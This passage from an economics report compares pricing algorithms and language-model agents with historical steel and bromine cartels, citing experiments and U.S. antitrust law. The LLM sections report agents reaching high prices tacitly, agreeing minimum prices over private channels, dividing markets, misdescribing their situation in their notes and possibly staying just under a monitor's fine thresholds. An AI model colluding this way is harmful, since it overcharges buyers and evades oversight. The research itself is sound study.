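Calvano and colleagues use Harrington's narrow definition of collusion, which requires rewards and punishments, and attribute other high prices to a "failure to optimize". One reason to keep the distinction is that a high price set by mistake should be more fragile than one protected by punishment, because any competent rival can profit by undercutting it. Another is that "collusion" suggests joint conduct, whereas each firm may have made its own error. Wu and Zeevi call such prices "failures to learn". *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites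 Hartline's similar argument that some of them are better understood as non-competitive behaviour by individual firms.

On the other hand, customers pay the same price whatever causes it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* quotes the view that the harm comes from high prices, "not the policy functions that produce those prices". Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also suggest that the narrow definition may need to expand, because it misses the case where a no-swap-regret learner faces a rival that randomises its prices as profitably as it can. Neither seller then makes an explicit threat or fails to optimise.

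Even Q-learning is hard to classify. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched 2,048 trained programs with a scripted seller that kept its price high until its rival undercut it, then charged the competitive price from then on. Within four periods, 77 percent of the programs had undercut it, and they never returned to cooperation. The researchers then wrote tables of the same size by hand that did punish undercutting, so the programs' tables could hold such a strategy, but the programs had not learned it. A well-planned undercut defeats the deterrence between trained partners, which the researchers call "incomplete".

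The narrow definition seems more useful for predicting whether a high price will last, but it is of little use for estimating how much customers lose in the meantime. By that definition, the demand-estimation mistake and the synchronised experiments are not tacit collusion, because neither seller keeps its price high for fear of a reaction. The random seller and the learner are a borderline case, because only one of them reacts. But if firms deliberately ignored their rivals' prices because they knew what would happen, the result would not be accidental.

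### Counterparts in steel

The demand-estimation mistake has no real counterpart among the steel producers, who knew that a small discount could win a rival's customers. The nail makers misjudged how far sales would fall when they raised prices, but they had set those prices by agreement, not from misleading sales records.

Steel prices did not move together by accident. One of Hansen and colleagues' variations, in which one seller instantly matched the other's price, comes closer to what the producers did. The median price in that variation was at least 0.65 at every noise level and reached 0.80 when there was little noise. Smaller mills that followed U.S. Steel's published list would have had a similar effect on the market, although they knew whose prices they were following.

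U.S. Steel also somewhat resembled the seller that never reacts, because its restraint in 1908 helped keep up the prices of the smaller mills that undercut it. But it set a list price instead of randomising, and its restraint ended with the open market of 1909.

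## Do language-model agents coordinate more as the steel producers did?

The sellers in the last two sections had only their own prices, sales and profits to learn from. A large language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, much of it written by people, before it sets a price. A firm can use one as a pricing agent by describing the product in ordinary words, listing past prices and asking for the next price.

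Language-model agents resemble the steel producers in two ways that Q-learning programs do not. They can write about the danger of a price war before one has happened, and they can agree on prices outright if they have a private message channel. In experiments, they often reach high prices within a few dozen periods, but they are much less consistent about punishing a rival that undercuts them.

### What the agent has before its first sale

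In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two such agents in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning, where the competitive price is about 1.473 and the monopoly price about 1.925. Each period, an agent receives a text with its unit cost, a price above which nobody will buy, and the last 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. The text also includes the plans and insights the agent wrote in the previous period. The agent replies with its observations, new plans and insights, and a price.

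The agents are instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instruction does not mention retaliation or price wars, and the agents are not told how demand works or that the competitor is also a program. They cannot send each other messages.

The agents keep notes because the model has no memory from one request to the next. In a simpler test with a single seller, the agent found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it could read its old notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them. Of the five models that Fish and colleagues tried on this simpler task in late 2023 and early 2024, only GPT-4 succeeded, so they used it in the main experiment. Claude 2.1 abandoned two of its three runs, in one case objecting that its advice might help to manipulate prices.

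### Two instructions, two price levels

Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the instruction that differed in only a few lines. In the cautious version, they told the agent to explore many strategies but "not take actions which undermine profitability". In the aggressive version, they suggested trying risky options as well, and added that pricing below the competitor usually means selling more.

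Each version ran 21 times for 300 periods, and both produced prices above the competitive level. With the cautious version, profits came close to the monopoly level, and some prices went above the monopoly price. With the aggressive version, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.689, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, and the profit gain was about 55 percent.

The cautious agents already knew about the effect of undercutting. Fresh agents answered yes all 20 times under each version when asked whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more. So the extra sentence changed how the agents used that knowledge.

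When one agent of each kind shared a market, both still charged more than the competitive price. The cautious agent charged more than its rival and earned less, like U.S. Steel when smaller mills sold just below its list prices.

The effect of a given phrase is hard to predict. Impatience should make high prices harder to sustain, so Fish and colleagues changed the aggressive version to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future, even one that plays it down, made the agents write about it more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports the opposite result. Outcomes followed the specified discount factor, with patient agents reaching high prices and impatient ones pricing competitively.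 A model may apply a numerical discount factor more easily than a general preference for early profit, but the two studies also differ in other ways.

Wording mattered even more in auctions where two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. When reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, agents often bid far below the item's value and earned 11.5 percent of that value on average. When reminded that higher bids win more often, they bid nearly the full value and earned 0.6 percent.

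Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the cautious instruction. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit gain was about 43 percent. GPT-5.2 still set high prices, but it fell further short of monopoly profit than GPT-4 had.

### Warnings about price wars, and how little retaliation followed

The agents' plans in the main experiment contained 88,419 sentences. Only 239 of them, about one in 370, mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 percent of the 221 came from agents given the cautious instruction, and those agents also charged higher prices.

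That is only a correlation, so Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences affect prices. They rewound each run to an early period, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence advising against drastic price drops or constant undercutting, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new prices averaged 0.039 higher than the original ones, less than a tenth of the difference between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered prices by 0.038.

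The procedure also erased the agent's notes on what it had learned. But it did so in both sets of trials, and prices rose in one and fell in the other, so the erasure cannot explain both results. The warning raised prices by 0.058 in runs with the aggressive instruction and by 0.020 in runs with the cautious one. The cautious agents were probably avoiding price wars already, even when their plans did not say so.

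The agents' actual retaliation was mild. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price responded to its rival's previous price, leaving out the first 100 periods. Under the cautious instruction, agents followed a rival's 10-cent price cut with a cut of about 1 cent on average, and roughly half of that carried over to the next period. Under the aggressive instruction, the response was about a fifth of a cent.

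If the cautious estimate also held for large cuts, a seller that permanently lowered its price from 1.78 to 1.62 would lead its rival to lower its price only to about 1.75, and the seller's own profit would rise by about 6 percent. A Q-learning rival in the same position dropped its price to 1.54. The estimate is an average over ordinary price movements, so it may miss a sharper reaction to a big cut. Still, it suggests that the agents held back from price cuts that their rivals would hardly have punished.

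Charles Schwab's fear of a "steel war" had a stronger basis than the warnings against price wars in the agents' plans. The rail pool had collapsed only eleven years before he testified, while the agents' market had never had a price war.

### Four sellers from four developers

Lee extended the experiment to four sellers, using small, cheap models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Each model ran with as little step-by-step reasoning as its developer's settings allowed. In this market the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Sellers have a strong incentive to undercut each other. If one charges 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 a period.

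Lee tested eleven combinations of models, running each one 20 times for 200 periods. The table shows eight of the combinations, with averages for the last 50 periods. The last column gives the number of runs in which prices had almost stopped changing.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
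| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

In most of the GPT runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, so GPT's negative figure does not mean fierce competition. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep most markets from settling.

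The other models' results depend largely on their opening prices. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods. During that time, Gemini and Claude sellers answered about half of all new undercuts with a cut of their own. Afterwards, Gemini sellers did so only 22 percent of the time and Claude sellers 18 percent, so prices stayed roughly level. Gemini's prices tended to stop falling at a higher level, so adding Gemini sellers usually raised the final market price.

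A seller could gain more by charging slightly less than the seller that held the price up. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The lower price gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 87 percent, against 59 percent for Gemini. Across all the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. In the market with one seller of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

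U.S. Steel lost market share in much the same way, but it eventually responded with the open market of 1909. The Gemini sellers mostly did not respond to the lower price during the remaining 150 periods.

After Lee corrects for the number of comparisons, most of the differences between a mixed market and the single-model markets for the same models could be due to chance. The ranking of models will also soon be out of date, as Lee expects. The large differences between the single-model markets are more reliable.

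More sellers can weaken coordination, as the theory predicts. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that three patient agents raised prices by 36 percent, four by 11 percent and five by 3 percent. But Lee's four Claude sellers charged 44 percent more than the competitive price, so the choice of model can matter more than the number of sellers.

### With a message channel and without one

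None of these sellers could talk to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game for three to eight agents, run both with and without communication between them. All the agents had the same wholesale cost, and each was trying to maximise its own profit.

Given a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which niches each would cover. By the third round they had agreed on minimum prices, which is explicit collusion in the economists' sense. Anthropic mentions no penalty for breaking the agreement, so it looks more like a gentlemen's agreement than a pool.

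The agents had no direct channel, but they matched each other's prices to the penny using a public board that listed them. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but does not report the prices. Sellers of identical goods also match each other's prices under full competition, as the two sellers in the first section's example do at a price of 10, so the matching alone does not show that buyers paid too much.

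*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) gives a clearer comparison. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices and trade when their offers are compatible. Sellers that could exchange messages tried to coordinate more often. They consistently asked for more than the competitive price, and their asking prices grew more alike over the 30 rounds. Sellers that could not exchange messages stopped asking for more than the competitive price after the first ten rounds, although their written reasoning still showed some inclination to cooperate.

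However, sellers with a message channel earned less in total over the 30 rounds than those without one, because their high asking prices brought in too little profit at first. They did better towards the end.

Unlike the silent sellers, the agents studied by Fish and colleagues reached high prices without exchanging messages. Buyers in the auction can refuse an offer and name a lower price, which may make high prices harder to sustain without discussion. Fish and colleagues suspect that their results understate the problem in real markets, where agents may have other ways to communicate. They cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models could communicate and did so to collude.

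Messages do not guarantee cooperation either. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment, which reduced everyone's reward. They could have used their messages to agree on a new plan, as the steel producers did at their meetings, but did not.

### A written ban, and a ban with fines

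When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not. A merchant worried about collusion can infer little from that answer about how several such agents will price in the same market.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether a written prohibition works better. Their market has two firms and two products, and the firms choose quantities instead of prices (Cournot competition). It follows an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), where the price of each product was 100 − Q/2, with Q the total quantity of that product on sale. One firm could make the first product for 40 and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed.

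If each firm maximizes its own profit given the other's output, the lower-cost producer of each product makes about 47 units and the other makes about 27. The price is then 63.33, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. The firms have then divided the market by product, whereas the steel pools divided it by tonnage, using quotas.

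In all ten runs that Lin and colleagues reported for these unequal costs, the firms divided the market almost completely. But they often produced far more than a monopolist would, roughly 80 of one product and 5 of the other. If those figures are units, the price was about 57.50, below the competitive 63.33, so firms can divide a market without charging a high price.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used newer models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, in same-model and mixed pairs. They ran each condition 90 times and scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with competition.

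| Condition | Average score | Runs with severe division |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban in the instructions | 3.02 | 44% |
| Public rules with fines | 1.82 | 6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, but its effect varied by model. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of xAI's Grok-4 Fast and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

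In the third condition, a separate program checked the quantities and market shares every round. A firm that crossed a threshold received a warning first, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. It could return to good standing if the market became less divided. Each round, both agents saw a notice with their current status and the penalties. The program never changed the quantities the agents chose.

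Such a fine deters a firm if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss, is at least as large as the gain from collusion. In the example above, dividing the market gains a firm about 356 a round. The first fine would take 35 percent of 1,800, or 630, so it deters only if the program catches at least 56 percent of offences. For the second fine, 26 percent is enough. (This treats every round separately, which the real scheme did not.)

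The threat of penalties alone did not stop the agents from dividing the market. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions. These fines pushed firms to stop dividing the market, whereas the steel pools' fines had protected a market division.

The experiment does not show how much buyers would gain from the fines. The score relies on the same signs of market division that triggered the fines, so the agents may have learned to stay under the thresholds while coordinating in some other way. The lower profits in the third condition do not show that the agents coordinated less, because the fines also reduced profits.

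### Do the stated reasons explain the prices?

In Lee's markets, the agents' written reasons were a poor guide to their prices. DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars in 53 percent of periods and Claude's in 4 percent. If worry about price wars were the main reason for high prices, DeepSeek should have charged more than Claude, but it charged much less. Agents may have more reason to mention price wars during a round of undercutting.

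The agents also misdescribed their own situation. In four all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at the opening 3.00, and the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. In half of the all-DeepSeek runs, a series of one-cent cuts brought prices close to the competitive level, but the agents wrote of tacit collusion. GPT's notes hardly ever mentioned cooperation, yet its prices were the highest. An investigator who relied on the notes would accuse some competitive sellers and overlook some that charged very high prices.

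Lee therefore treats the notes as description, not as evidence of what caused a price. The experiment with replaced plans is better evidence because it changed the text and measured the effect. It shows that such sentences can move a price by a few cents, which leaves most of the gap between competitive and observed prices unexplained.

The steel executives explained their prices years after the dinners. A language-model agent writes its plans before setting its next price and reads them when choosing that price, so the plans can at least affect what it does.

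### Shared training as a business culture

The steel producers knew each other and the customs of their trade. Language models trained on similar text might share comparable knowledge, which would help them coordinate without communicating.

Copies of one model behave alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on the same game independently gave their version of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Gemini's opening price of 3.00 is another example of this similarity. It gives all the sellers the same starting figure, which solves the first problem of any price agreement. But the shared figure can be a bad one, as it was in the four frozen runs.

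The evidence for a culture shared by all language models is weaker. Developers presumably train their models on much of the same public text, yet profits in Lee's single-model markets ranged from near-monopoly levels to zero. However, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that mixed pairs divided their markets about as much as pairs of the same model. Sellers may therefore not need identical habits to coordinate, as long as each tends to leave a stable arrangement alone.

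*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* paired language-model agents with Q-learning programs, and prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 periods. According to the paper, this happened because a Q-learning program cannot interpret the language models' attempts to cooperate. That would fit the idea of a shared culture. The short run is another possible explanation, because with the settings described earlier, a Q-learning program would still be choosing almost every price at random after 1,000 periods.

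Fish and colleagues say the source of the agents' caution about price wars is also unknown, because nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour precisely to particular documents in its training data. They suggest that published antitrust cases and research papers, including their own, could make future models more likely to price this way.

Even a strong common habit among agents would lack the personal accountability of the producers' culture. A steel executive who broke his word could expect to face the same rivals at the next meeting. Anthropic points out that its agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them.

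## Which parts of the steel producers' method do algorithms reproduce?

Pricing algorithms reproduce the steel producers' price wars, but not their meetings, fines or payments to outsiders. The table compares the algorithms with the producers on the tasks set out at the start and on falling demand, which helped break several pools. The table leaves out language-model agents with a private message channel because they can agree on prices outright, much as the producers did.

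| Task | Steel producers | Pricing algorithms | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling on a price | Meetings, price lists, a Pittsburgh base price | Long trial and error, or a language model's habitual opening price | Carries over in changed form |
| Dividing sales | Tonnage quotas | Some language models split products between them; Q-learning programs have no counterpart | Carries over in changed form, for language models only |
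| Noticing price cuts | Inspectors, audited reports, talk at meetings | Reading rivals' posted prices | Carries over in changed form |
| Punishing by price war | Open markets, as in 1909 | A price cut, then a gradual recovery | Carries over |
| Punishing by fine | Fines and forfeited deposits | None | Does not carry over |
| Coping with newcomers | Payments to outsiders, rebates to loyal wholesalers | None | Does not carry over |
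| Coping with falling demand | Meetings to agree on a lower price | Relearning, with no way to propose a new price | Does not carry over |

The analogy depends mostly on whether the producers' meetings affected their prices (the first row). If the meetings made little difference, algorithms that never meet may be doing much the same thing as the producers. Laboratory experiments can test whether talking affects prices, because they can remove it and leave the rest of the market unchanged.

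### What talking adds

People who cannot talk to each other rarely collude in groups larger than two. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) had groups of two to five people choose how much to produce. Pairs colluded a little, groups of three produced about the competitive quantity, and groups of four or five never colluded.

In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) tested what happens when sellers can talk. Groups of two, four, six or eight students sold an identical good that cost nothing to make. The cheapest seller served all 300 customers, who would each pay up to 100. The students first set prices for 29 periods without communicating. For another 24 periods, the same groups could exchange nonbinding typed messages for a minute before each decision.

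All 24 groups charged more once they could talk. Because the good cost nothing, the average selling price is also the percentage of monopoly profit the sellers earned. The last column gives the profit gains of the Q-learning programs Calvano and colleagues trained.

| Sellers | People in silence | People with messages | Q-learning programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 94% | 85% |
| 4 | 6% | 81% | 56% |
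| 6 | 3% | 65% | not tested |
| 8 | 1% | 55% | not tested |

The programs did much better than people who could not communicate, but the conditions favored the programs. In the human experiment, a seller who undercut three others nearly quadrupled its profit for that period. In the programs' market, which had two sellers with different products, undercutting raised a seller's profit by only about 10 percent. The programs also trained for hundreds of thousands of periods, and people may need more time too. When Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2015) let groups of two and three play for 1,200 periods, the outcomes were very competitive at first but slowly became more collusive.

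Talking kept prices higher even after it stopped. In six further groups of four, students could talk in the first part of the experiment but not in the second. They charged 89 on average while they could talk and 67 afterwards, compared with 6 for groups of four that had never talked. Their prices drifted down during the silent part. Extra practice does not explain the difference, because groups that stayed silent throughout still charged less than 6 in the second part.

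The rail price of $28 similarly lasted for years after the pool's meetings had ended.

### Announcing a price and discussing it

Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016), in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, compared the effects of announcing prices and discussing them. In their experiment, 242 students sold an identical good in groups of two to four for at least 40 periods. Some groups could not communicate. In others, each seller could make a non-binding announcement of the price it intended to charge, and in the rest, sellers could chat for a minute before each decision. The competitive price was 54 or 55 and the monopoly price was 102. The table gives average prices for periods 21 to 40.

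| Sellers | No contact | Announcements | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, equal costs | 69.5 | 79.5 | 98.9 |
| 2, unequal costs | 63.0 | 70.6 | 99.5 |
| 3, equal costs | 56.3 | 57.7 | not tested |
| 4, equal costs | not tested | 59.2 | 93.4 |

Announcements helped some pairs of sellers coordinate but did almost nothing for larger groups. Harrington and colleagues suggest a reason. If one of three sellers announces a high price, the second may believe it but doesn't know whether the third does, so it can't be sure that raising its own price is safe. In a conversation, each seller can see that the others have agreed.

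Levenstein reports that an attempt to raise bromine prices failed in 1903 when some firms raised their published price and others did not follow. For seven weeks, quotations ranged from 25 to 43 cents a pound.

At the committee meetings of Gary's time, each steel producer stated the price he intended to charge. The experiment suggests that such announcements alone would not have been enough for a dozen companies to coordinate prices. But the producers had usually discussed the state of trade first, and they had U.S. Steel to follow, whereas the students had no leader. Harrington and colleagues concede that announcements seem to have worked for airlines, which differ from one another far more than the students did, so announcements may be more effective than the experiment suggests.

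The effect of communication on prices also depends on its content. In an experiment by Andres, an economist at the University of Potsdam, talk raised prices only when it was very explicit about how the cartel planned to behave. In *Communication and Market Sharing*, Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020) compared hard information, which others can verify, with soft information, which they can't. Hard information raised prices slightly, and soft information raised them substantially. An audited output report is hard information, while a producer's pledge about next month's price is soft. If the result applies to steel, the producers' pledges may have raised prices more than the accountants' audits did.

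### A starting price suggested by software

Software can also suggest a price to sellers who never talk. Hillenbrand and colleagues ran a laboratory market in which 483 pairs of people wrote if-then pricing rules. Each pair's rules competed for five rounds of 50 periods, and the pair could revise them between rounds. The competitive price was 2 and the highest possible price was 10. The average price was 3.43 when people wrote their rules without help, and a warning about price wars raised it to 4.13.

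The average price reached 5.28 when sellers saw an on-screen explanation that both would earn more if they started at 10 and copied each other's prices. They could enter that rule by pressing a single button. This resembles a steel meeting at which someone names the price, except that no seller promises anything or learns whether its competitor has pressed the button. Only 40 percent of the rules in this version were copying rules, which may be why prices stayed far below 10.

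The suggestions worked largely through the opening price. Once Hillenbrand and colleagues controlled for it, none of the differences between the versions was statistically significant. Prices changed little after the first ten periods, so a pair that started low usually stayed low.

Hillenbrand and colleagues also had language models write the rules. Two models that used extended reasoning often wrote rules that started with a high price and then copied the competitor's. In 15 pairs where both sellers used extended reasoning, prices averaged 5.20, about the same as for people who had been told what to do. Across all 75 mixed pairs, which included models without extended reasoning, the average was 3.55, close to that of people working without help. So some models can find a high-price rule without a meeting or long training, but their competitor may not have found one.

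### Noticing and punishing price cuts

The steel producers needed inspectors and meetings because discounts were private and buyers lied about them. A program that reads a competitor's posted price avoids both problems, at least where customers pay the posted price. Detecting price cuts is therefore the one task that algorithms may do better than the pools did.

Trained Q-learning programs also punish undercutting more consistently than people who can talk. In Fonseca and Normann's talking groups, there were 19 occasions when someone charged 99 after everyone had charged 100. In eight of them, the price fell no further in the next period. The others complained, the offender apologised, and they went back to charging about 100. In one pair, the offender offered to charge 100 next time while the other seller took the sale at 99. By contrast, when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one program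 to undercut, the rival cut its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs.

People had good reason to avoid price wars because they found them hard to end. When sellers could talk to each other and their group's price fell below 99, it returned to 99 or 100 in the next period only 19 percent of the time with two sellers, and 5 percent with eight. Trained programs usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods.

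One group of eight held the price at 100 for twelve periods. Then a seller charged 99, and another warned, "if you do it again - its heading for 1's". The first seller did it again, but nobody retaliated until after two more periods of undercutting. The retaliation came too late to restore the price, and prices averaged 38 for the rest of the experiment. U.S. Steel also tolerated undercutting for months before it acted in 1909, but its punishment worked, perhaps because the company was big enough to take most of the new orders.

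Talking can also end a price war that began by mistake. In 1902 the two main distributors of bromine products cut their prices because they assumed that the chemical manufacturer Herbert Dow was about to undercut them. Levenstein reports that the war ended after six weeks, when Dow and one of the distributors exchanged letters promising not to undercut the published price. A pricing program can only change its own price and wait for the other program to respond.

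### Dividing sales between unequal sellers

Steel producers used quotas to divide orders among mills. Buyers cared mainly about price, so when prices were equal, someone had to decide which mill got an order, and larger mills wanted more than an equal share. Most algorithm experiments avoid this problem because the products in the standard simulated market differ, so each seller keeps some customers even when prices are equal.

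In the experiment by Harrington and colleagues, some pairs of sellers with unequal costs divided sales in elaborate ways when they could chat. In one pair, the high-cost seller charged 82 and limited itself to 42 units, leaving 18 customers for its competitor, which charged 90. Each earned 1,440 a period. Another pair took turns staying out of the market. Without chat, unequal pairs charged more when they could announce prices, but showed little sign of coordinating.

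Q-learning programs also often settle on unequal prices or alternate between prices, but only because of how their tables happened to develop. They have no means of negotiating a share. The language-model agents that specialised in different products came closer to a quota, although at least some of them specialised without raising prices.

### People and programs in the same market

Studies that compare people and programs more directly give mixed results, and they depend heavily on who chooses the program.

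| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Werner | Programs replace people, two sellers | Prices rise or stay the same |
| Werner | Programs replace people, three sellers | Prices rise if most sellers are programs and the people are inexperienced |
| Normann and Sternberg | One program and two people, against three people | More collusion with the program |
| Kasberger and colleagues | Q-learning and people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma | Programs tend to cooperate less |
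| *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* | People may hand pricing to a collusive program, or override its advice | Lower prices than when people set them alone |

Werner (2025) and Normann and Sternberg (*Hybrid Collusion*, 2021) decided in advance which sellers would be programs. Both studies found that programs can reduce competition, even in groups of three, where people rarely manage to collude without talking.

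Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Cooperation* that Q-learning programs did worst compared with people when cooperation was risky or was not in a player's interest. They also often used different strategies from people. A high profit gain in one simulated market therefore doesn't mean programs generally cooperate better than people.

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, people could choose whether to use a self-learning pricing program that could collude. They used it more when they could override its decisions, but with or without that option, prices were lower than when people set them without the program. A program that coordinates well with copies of itself may do badly once a manager can refuse to use it or ignore its advice. Carnegie created a similar problem for the steel pools by leaving agreements whenever it suited him.

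### Were the promises only ornament?

The pledges arguably mattered little. No court would enforce them, so a producer who broke one lost his rivals' good opinion and whatever business they took from him. Fonseca and Normann note that in most economic theory, sellers have the same incentive to keep a price high whether or not they have talked about it. Judge Woolley's finding that the dinners worked as well as the bonded pools suggests that the formal parts of an agreement added little.

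The bromine trade provides direct evidence of fear. In the mid-1890s, Dow's Midland Chemical Company could make more than 350,000 pounds of bromine a year. In 1897 it signed a five-year contract limiting it to 200,000, largely because it believed that the pool's distributors held 800,000 pounds in stock and would dump it. Its treasurer predicted that the company would come out of a fight "with feathers gone, minus a leg, wings broken, and breath spasmodic".

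If fear of retaliation kept steel prices high, then Q-learning programs resemble the producers in the most important respect. Programs with no memory of past prices can't retaliate, and their profits are close to competitive.

The experiments with messages are strong evidence against this view. After the twentieth period of each part, Fonseca and Normann's market had a five-in-six chance of continuing, which works like a discount factor of 0.833. The first twenty periods were guaranteed, so the students' effective patience was somewhat higher early on. Four equal sellers need a discount factor of only 0.75 to sustain a high price by threat alone, yet silent groups of four charged 6. Groups of eight that could talk averaged 55, even though eight sellers need 0.875 and theory predicts that they would fail. Messages changed neither the profit from undercutting nor the ways rivals could retaliate,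 and the talking groups seldom made threats.

So the promises mattered because each seller learned from them what the others were going to charge, which fear alone could not have revealed. Levenstein likewise concludes that unenforceable agreements helped bromine producers expect cooperation and settle on one of many possible arrangements. Even the threat to Dow's company depended on communication, because the company asked for proof of the stocks before it believed they existed.

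Retaliation explains why a shared price lasts much better than it explains how sellers reach one. The steel history therefore partly explains why Q-learning programs keep a high price once they have reached it, since undercutting reduces their profit as it did a large steel mill's. It explains little about how they reached that price, because they did so through long training rather than meetings. If training stops early, prices can stay near the competitive level. The history is even less useful for explaining programs that charge high prices because they have misjudged demand.

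### Would the pools' troubles break algorithmic coordination?

New competitors would probably cause similar trouble for pricing algorithms. Random entry weakened coordination in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, but none of the experiments described here included newcomers drawn by high prices, like those the nail pool faced. The nail and rail pools also paid outsiders to stay idle, which the programs can't do, although their owners could.

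Secret discounts threaten coordination wherever the posted price differs from what buyers actually pay. As noted earlier, programs had more trouble colluding when they saw only a rival's average price. An online seller that hides discounts in coupons or private offers might therefore weaken coordination, much as a steel mill did by selling bolts and spikes cheaply.

In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, unequal costs lowered the profit gain only moderately, and unequal demand did not prevent high prices either. The simulations don't test unequal capacity, because either program can supply as many customers as it attracts. A firm with a large new plant to fill, as Carnegie's had when it left the beam pool, might replace its pricing software.

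Debt weakened some pools too. Levenstein, drawing on Lamoreaux, explains that nail makers had borrowed to build their mills and cared more about sales now than about high prices later, when they might be bankrupt. A pricing algorithm's discount factor, the weight it gives future profits, doesn't change when its owner runs short of cash. That could make algorithmic coordination more stable than a pool until the owner overrides the software.

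A lasting fall in demand could be the most disruptive. In the earlier numerical example, a program's table listed a value of 6.45 for staying at the high price and 6.43 for undercutting. If demand suddenly halved, one period of lower profit would reduce the value of staying to about 6.42. The value of undercutting would remain 6.43, because the program had not tried it since demand fell. The program would therefore undercut in the next period, and its rival would probably retaliate. Both would then have to relearn the value of each price.

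This is only an illustration, and the two programs might eventually find a new high price. Calvano and colleagues found that random swings in demand did little damage to coordination, but their programs had trained with those swings from the start. None of the experiments described here includes a single lasting collapse in demand, such as the drop in rail orders in 1896.

The rail makers could argue with each other about what price to charge. According to Levenstein, Illinois Steel told the pool in 1896 that a lower price would bring in enough extra orders to raise everyone's profit. When the pool refused, the company cut its price openly to force a change of policy. A pricing program would have no way to tell a price cut made for that purpose from an attempt to take its customers.

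## Does antitrust law reach high prices that nobody agreed on?

U.S. antitrust law generally does not reach high prices that nobody agreed on. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and courts read those words together as requiring an agreement. An agreement on price is illegal even if it soon collapses. Without one, sellers who arrive at the same price by watching each other do not break the law, even if their customers pay just as much as they would under an agreement.

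Courts judge most business agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn price fixing between competitors "per se", so sellers cannot defend themselves by showing that the price was fair. Price fixing is also a crime, and customers who overpaid can sue for three times their loss.

### Promises that were unenforceable and also illegal

Before the Sherman Act, American judges had usually just refused to enforce price-fixing contracts. The Act made these contracts an offence, so the government could sue a pool's members for agreeing on prices, while the members still could not sue each other for breaking the agreement.

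In *United States v. Trans-Missouri Freight Association* (1897), railways west of the Missouri River had formed an association that voted on freight rates at monthly meetings. A member could depart from a decision by giving written notice. The railways argued that their rates were reasonable and that Congress had meant the Sherman Act to forbid only unreasonable restraints, the kind that judges had always refused to enforce. The Supreme Court rejected this reading by five votes to four. In 1911 it accepted that the Act covers only unreasonable restraints, but it has continued to treat price fixing as unreasonable whatever the price.

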